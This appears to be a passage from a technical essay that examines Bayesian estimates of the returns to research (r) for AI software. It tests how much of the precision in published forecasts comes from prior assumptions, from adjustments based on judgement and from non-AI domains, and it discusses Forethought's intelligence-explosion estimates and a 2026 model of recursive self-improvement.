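An estimate of r for AI can look precise even when most of its precision comes from chess engines or the American economy. With a normal prior and normal data on the log scale, the two precisions add up, so the AI data supply a share of

(1/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

where e is the log standard error of the AI estimate and s is the log standard deviation of the prior. This precision share is also the fraction of the prior's variance that the AI data remove.

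Suppose an analyst combines a new estimate of r for language models with the five-domain pool. The pool's prediction for a new domain has a log variance of about 0.256, or a precision of 3.9. If the new estimate is as precise as the one for vision, with a log standard error of 0.33, its precision is 9.2 and it supplies 70% of the total precision. Its share falls to 37% if the log standard error is 0.66, and to 20% if it is 1.0.

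The pool also contains some AI data. Vision and reinforcement learning carry about 39% of the weight on the shared mean, and chess alone carries about 35%. The next table divides the pool's contribution in those proportions.

| Log standard error of the language-model estimate | Its own data | Vision and reinforcement learning | Chess, SAT solvers and linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 70% | 12% | 18% |
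| 0.66 | 37% | 24% | 39% |
| 1.0 | 20% | 31% | 49% |

In the middle row, 61% of the result comes from AI data. For an analyst who considers image recognition a poor guide to language models, only 37% comes from relevant AI data.

The same division works for the domains already in the pool. In the pooled estimate for vision, 77% of the weight is on the two AI domains. For reinforcement learning, the share is 58%, and the other 42% is on software that isn't AI.

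### Checking the influence of a prior

Statisticians have several ways to find out whether a prior is driving a result. The pooled estimate for reinforcement learning is a good test case because neither source dominates it. With τ held at 0.43, the other four domains predict an r of 1.33, with a log standard deviation of 0.52. The domain's own estimate is 1.58, with a log standard error of 0.63. Combining them gives the pooled r of 1.42, and the domain's own data supply 40% of the precision. (The weight on the shared mean was 69%, but reinforcement learning contributes to that mean.)

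The simplest check is to compare the prior with the posterior. Here the 90% interval narrows from 0.57–3.1 in the prior to 0.74–2.75 in the posterior, so the data add some information, but not much. This comparison works well for finding parameters that the data barely affect, such as τ in the five-domain pool.

Comparing a parameter's prior and posterior variances can mislead when the data constrain only a combination of parameters. Suppose ln λ and ln β have identical, independent normal priors and the data determine only their difference, ln r. The variance of each then falls by exactly half, although the data contain no information about whether both are high or both are low. In the published posterior for vision, the variances of ln λ and ln β fell by roughly two thirds, and this effect accounts for a good part of that drop. An analyst should also compare the prior and posterior variances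 of combinations such as λβ.

Morita, Thall and Müller proposed a different measure in 2008, the prior's effective sample size, which is the number of observations that would make a nearly uninformative prior as concentrated as the actual one. For a normal prior with variance s² and observations with variance e², this equals e²/s². In the reinforcement learning example it is 0.40/0.27, or about 1.5, so the other four domains add about as much information as one and a half more studies of reinforcement learning. The economy-wide prior, taken at face value, adds more information than two studies as precise as the one for vision.

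Those numbers are useful because people can argue about them. Someone who would never accept a productivity series in place of two vision studies can conclude that the prior is too narrow. However, the calculation doesn't use the observed value of r, so it can't show whether the prior and the data disagree.

Power-scaling can show how sensitive a posterior is to the prior and to the data. Kallioinen and colleagues developed it into a routine diagnostic. The analyst raises the prior to a power slightly above or below 1, checks how far the posterior moves, and then does the same with the likelihood. If the posterior responds to changes in the prior but hardly at all to changes in the likelihood, the data are weak. If it responds strongly to both, the prior and the data probably conflict.

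Doubling the prior's power in the reinforcement learning example lowers the median r from 1.42 to 1.39 and raises the probability that r exceeds 1 from 81% to 85%. Halving it gives 1.47 and 79%. The median is stable because the prior and the likelihood have similar centres, even though the prior supplies 60% of the precision. For vision with the economy-wide prior, doubling the prior's power lowers r from 0.43 to 0.34, while doubling the likelihood's power raises it to nearly 0.6. This is the pattern expected when the prior and the likelihood conflict.

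Evans and Moshonov test for conflict directly. Before seeing the data, the prior and the error model together predict a distribution for the estimate. The test calculates the probability of an estimate at least as surprising as the actual one, where a more surprising value is one with a lower predicted density. For normal distributions this is the ordinary two-sided p-value of

z = (y − m) / √(s² + e²)

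Reinforcement learning has a z of 0.2 and a p-value of 0.83, so there is no sign of conflict.

SAT solvers are a harder case. With τ at 0.43, the other four domains predict an r of 1.12, and the published SAT estimate of 3.54 is 1.6 standard deviations above that (p = 0.11). But that τ was estimated with SAT solvers included. Without them, the estimated τ is zero, the predicted r is 0.97, and 3.54 is 2.4 standard deviations above it (p = 0.015). A test tends to miss conflicts when the domain being tested has itself raised the estimate of τ.

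The conflict test has little power when the data are noisy, and a vague enough prior passes it whatever the data are. It also doesn't show whether the prior or the data are wrong.

### What the precision share leaves out

All of these calculations take the likelihood as given, and for AI software the likelihood contains most of the assumptions.

The published estimate for vision started from a prior on r with a log standard deviation of 2.2 and ended with a log standard error of 0.33. By the formula, the data supplied 98% of the precision. Yet the estimate is narrow only because the chosen time scale made steady growth the typical outcome, so the 98% figure depends on counting that assumption as part of the model. If the analyst drops it and allows any growth path, the data's share is close to zero, and the formula can't be used to decide which description is fairer.

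The Jones law also assumes that research input drives progress. Erdil and colleagues argue that any serious measure of input should at least let an analyst reject λ = 0, the hypothesis that research effort makes no difference. They report that often no available measure passes this test. The chess data do, but the test can't be run on a domain with only one growth rate.

The share also doesn't depend on the choice of input measure. If a broader count of vision researchers grew half as fast, the growth ratio would double but the share would stay the same. A more careful error model could include uncertainty about the input measure in e, which would lower the share, but someone would have to decide how large that uncertainty is.

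The choice of domains changes the share, sometimes a lot, and so can a correction to one domain's rate of progress. With the slower doubling time for SAT solvers, based on measured hardware gains instead of Moore's law, τ falls from 0.43 to 0.08. The pool's prediction becomes much narrower, and a language-model estimate with a log standard error of 0.66 supplies 7% of the precision instead of 37%. With τ at 1, it would supply 74%. The AI data are the same in all three cases.

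Every series measures research by humans (with growing AI help in the latest years), while the feedback loop concerns research by AI. This may be the largest omission. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) deal with it by combining human researchers, AI researchers and experimental computing into a single quantity, research effort. They state that this assumes all three interact with existing progress in the same way, which lets them use the human record to predict the effect of AI labour. They also think the field poorly understands how humans and AI systems differ as researchers.

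The analyst can represent this gap by setting the log of r for AI researchers equal to the log of r for human researchers plus a random error with standard deviation δ. If δ is 0.5, even a perfect measurement of the human r leaves a 90% interval for the AI r that extends a factor of 2.3 in each direction. The precision of the vision estimate, as evidence about AI researchers, falls from 9.2 to 2.8. No dataset for estimating δ exists yet.

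### What Forethought's estimates of r are built from

The best-known published forecasts of the feedback loop start from a measured r and adjust it in steps, so readers can see where each part of the final value came from. They use neither a hierarchical model nor a formal prior.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, puts the most weight on the vision estimate of 1.4. It lists the estimates for chess, reinforcement learning, SAT solvers and linear programming as less relevant. It also roughly calculates an r of around 4 for algorithms in general, because the median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year. The report advises treating this figure with particular caution.

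Training methods combine with later improvements, such as fine-tuning and software tools built around the model, and this might raise r by up to a factor of 2. Better software makes AI more capable as well as cheaper, which could plausibly raise r by another factor of 2. Applying both adjustments in full to the vision estimate would give an r of 5.6. The report's best guess for r is about 1 to 4.

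The next step adjusts for computing power, which grew throughout the historical record but would stay fixed in the scenario. This lowers the range of r to about 0.5 to 2. The data from AI and the other domains don't change in this step, so the judgement about fixed hardware moves r = 1 from the bottom of the range to its middle.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), published in August of that year, gives a number for each step.

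| Step | r after the step | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in vision | 1.4 | AI data, with an assumed growth path |
| Better training makes models more capable (×2) | 2.8 | Small machine-learning experiments (×1.7) and studies of human productivity (×2.5), weighed by judgement |
| Improvements after the main training (×1.45) | 4 | Judgement |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 | Judgement |
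| The scale of hardware stays fixed (×9/16) | 1.7 | AI data |
| Returns get worse, as in most other fields (−0.5) | 1.2 | Other fields, and a guess about the limits of software |
| Range a factor of 3 either way | 0.4 to 3.6 | Judgement |

The ×9/16 adjustment replaces the nine-month doubling time for vision with the 16-month doubling time OpenAI measured at a fixed level of performance. OpenAI's figure, used directly with the same author counts, gives a growth ratio of about 0.8. The AI measurements that best match the fixed-hardware scenario therefore give an r below 1, and the steps based mostly on judgement raise it back to 1.2.

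Forethought uses a log-uniform distribution for r between 0.4 and 3.6, so equal intervals of ln r are equally likely. This gives a 58% probability that r exceeds 1, which Forethought rounds to 60%. Small changes to a single step of the estimate can change this probability substantially. If the capability factor were 1.7, as in the machine-learning experiments, the median would be about 1.0 and the probability 51%. If it were 2.5, as in the human studies, the median would be 1.5 and the probability 68%. If improvements after the main training added nothing, the probability would be 41%.

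The precision share doesn't apply when an analyst multiplies an estimate by a series of uncertain factors, because each factor adds variance on the log scale, whereas combining independent estimates adds precision. Forethought's range of 0.4 to 3.6 is narrow for the steps that produced it. Its log variance is 0.40. The published error in the vision estimate accounts for 0.11 of that, or 27%, which leaves 0.29 for the five adjustments. If their errors are independent and equally large, each adjustment can be off by only a factor of about 1.3. That seems too confident for the improvements after the main training, where there is almost nothing to measure. Including the error in vision's doubling time reduces the factor to only about 1.1 for each adjustment.

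### The adjustment toward the average field

The last downward step is an informal version of the economy-wide prior. Forethought observes that returns diminish more steeply in most fields than in software, so software may come to resemble the average field. It assumes that software can improve by about ten orders of magnitude before it reaches its limits, and that r falls by an equal amount with each one, from 1.7 to zero. That is a drop of 0.17 per order of magnitude, so about three orders of magnitude of improvement by 2030 would lower r by 0.5.

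A formal prior centred on the economy-wide value of 0.25 would also lower the estimate from 1.7 to 1.2 if it had 18% of the weight on a log scale. Given the published error for vision, such a prior would need a log standard deviation of about 0.7. By that standard, the adjustment is moderate.

Unlike a prior, which would reflect doubt about whether r is 1.7 today, the adjustment is a forecast that r will decline from 1.7. The size of the decline depends on how far software is from its limits. If it were six orders of magnitude away, the same step would lower r to 0.85, and if it were sixteen, only to about 1.4. When Davidson first set out these steps in an online discussion, another forecaster suspected that returns would fall slowly at first and then sharply near the limits, in which case most of the 0.5 decline would come later.

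A variant of the model simulates a gradual build-up of AI assistance, so it drops the adjustment and uses a median r of 1.7. It also starts three orders of magnitude further from the limits. With both changes, the probability of at least ten years of AI progress within one year rises from 17% to 32%.

### Does a formal model overstate the evidence?

The August forecast has three inputs besides r, all based on less data than r is. The first is how much faster software progress becomes when AI takes over all the research. Forethought estimates 2 to 32 times, based largely on surveys and interviews. In one survey, five AI researchers gave answers from 2 to 20 times for overall AI progress. The second is how much progress responds to extra parallel labour, which combines an assumed λ of 0.6 with an assumed labour share of one half. The third is the distance to the limits of software, from 6 to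 16 orders of magnitude, which Forethought calls a massive remaining uncertainty.

Even the estimate of the current pace of software progress depends partly on judgement. The measured doubling time for training efficiency is eight or nine months. Forethought shortens this to six months to include improvements made after the main training, and then to three months because it counts gains in capability as extra researchers.

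The model draws each input at random many times. It gives about a 60% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year, and a 20% chance of at least ten.

One reader objected that the forecast's equations and simulations were far more detailed than the knowledge behind them. For example, the forecast estimated that better data would give a gain of between 3 and 300 times, and the reader asked what ruled out 3,000 or 3 million. The reader also argued that many people who rely on the forecast would never study its inputs, and would take the detail as a sign that the evidence constrains the answer.

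Davidson replied that the model was only four lines of code, and the paper was long because it examined each input from several angles. He agreed that the limits were especially speculative and that a wider range would be reasonable. But he thought dropping the simulation would have made the forecast worse, because readers could not have seen what the assumptions implied or substituted their own. He removed the word "exactly" from the description of what the paper forecasts.

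Publishing the steps made the forecast easier to criticise, because without them nobody could calculate that each adjustment has room for an error of only about 1.3. But a reader who sees only the 60% can't tell that the measured AI inputs alone imply an r slightly below 1. The paper does warn that guesswork significantly influences its results and that nobody should trust the exact numbers.

The forecasts of the most extreme outcomes are also the most sensitive to the distance to the limits, which is the input with the least evidence. In response to another comment, Davidson raised the upper end of one part of that distance by six orders of magnitude. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, but the chance of ten years of progress rose by about ten percentage points.

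### The 2026 model of recursive self-improvement

Cunningham and colleagues try to measure the feedback loop as it is now, with humans still doing much of the research. In their model, AI progress accelerates without any growth in outside inputs if

(return to research) × (response of research effort to capabilities) × (response of capabilities to efficiency) > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so it corresponds to r. The other two terms have to be estimated here. In the simple loop, where doubling efficiency doubles research input, they multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1.

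They take efficiency and research effort to be both tripling each year, which gives a return to research of 1. They measure capabilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's common scale for benchmark scores. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training computation increases by a factor of e (2.7), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more computation. They say there is almost no evidence on how much research effort responds to capabilities, so they calculate the threshold this response would have to reach, which is 1/6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each extra point on the index.

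The paper's rough comparison is a 9% productivity gain per point of capability. Engineers at Anthropic, surveyed for the system card of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, reported that AI made them about four times as productive. Capabilities had risen by 16 points since early 2025, when the benefit of AI tools was still unclear, and the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. The paper concludes that the loop was not yet self-sustaining but was getting stronger.

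The gap between 9% and 15% is well within the error of the first term. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, which was Ho's best guess in February 2026, and research effort still triples, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. It would be just enough if efficiency grew roughly sevenfold a year, which is inside Ho's 80% interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. But research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding had risen 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out because they don't know what fraction of spending it represents.

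The 9% figure could be too high or too low. They consider the fourfold gain behind it very likely an overestimate, and a twofold gain would give only about 4% a point. The figure also describes engineering tasks, which are only part of research. But it is an average over 16 points, while the condition depends on the current response, which could be higher. If the last four points brought a doubling, which is half of the fourfold gain on the log scale, the recent response would be about 19% a point and the loop would be above the threshold.

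A second method in the paper gives a lower figure. It multiplies the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by a factor for how much capability counts relative to the number of AI workers. A 2023 study put that factor at 0.15 to 0.3. To reach 15%, companies would have to spend at least half of their research budgets on running models. Even the 9% would require about 30% to 60%. Cunningham and colleagues found no data on this share but think it is probably still low. If so, either the reported productivity gains are too high or the 2023 factor is out of date.

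In a note for METR, two of the paper's nine authors named the effect of capabilities on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain relationship in the model. They wrote that the calibration was very loose and meant as a first draft. The paper discusses several bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fade, such as data and computing for experiments, but the two authors did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

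They think AI companies could settle much of this by publishing more. The most useful figures would be the computation used to train models since 2024, how research spending divides between staff, experiments and running models, and the share of technical advances that AI produces. On the balance between labour and computing, they call the findings of Whitfill and Wu, two of their own co-authors, inconclusive. The ideal test would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of each, but that would be expensive. A much cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing, and with both.
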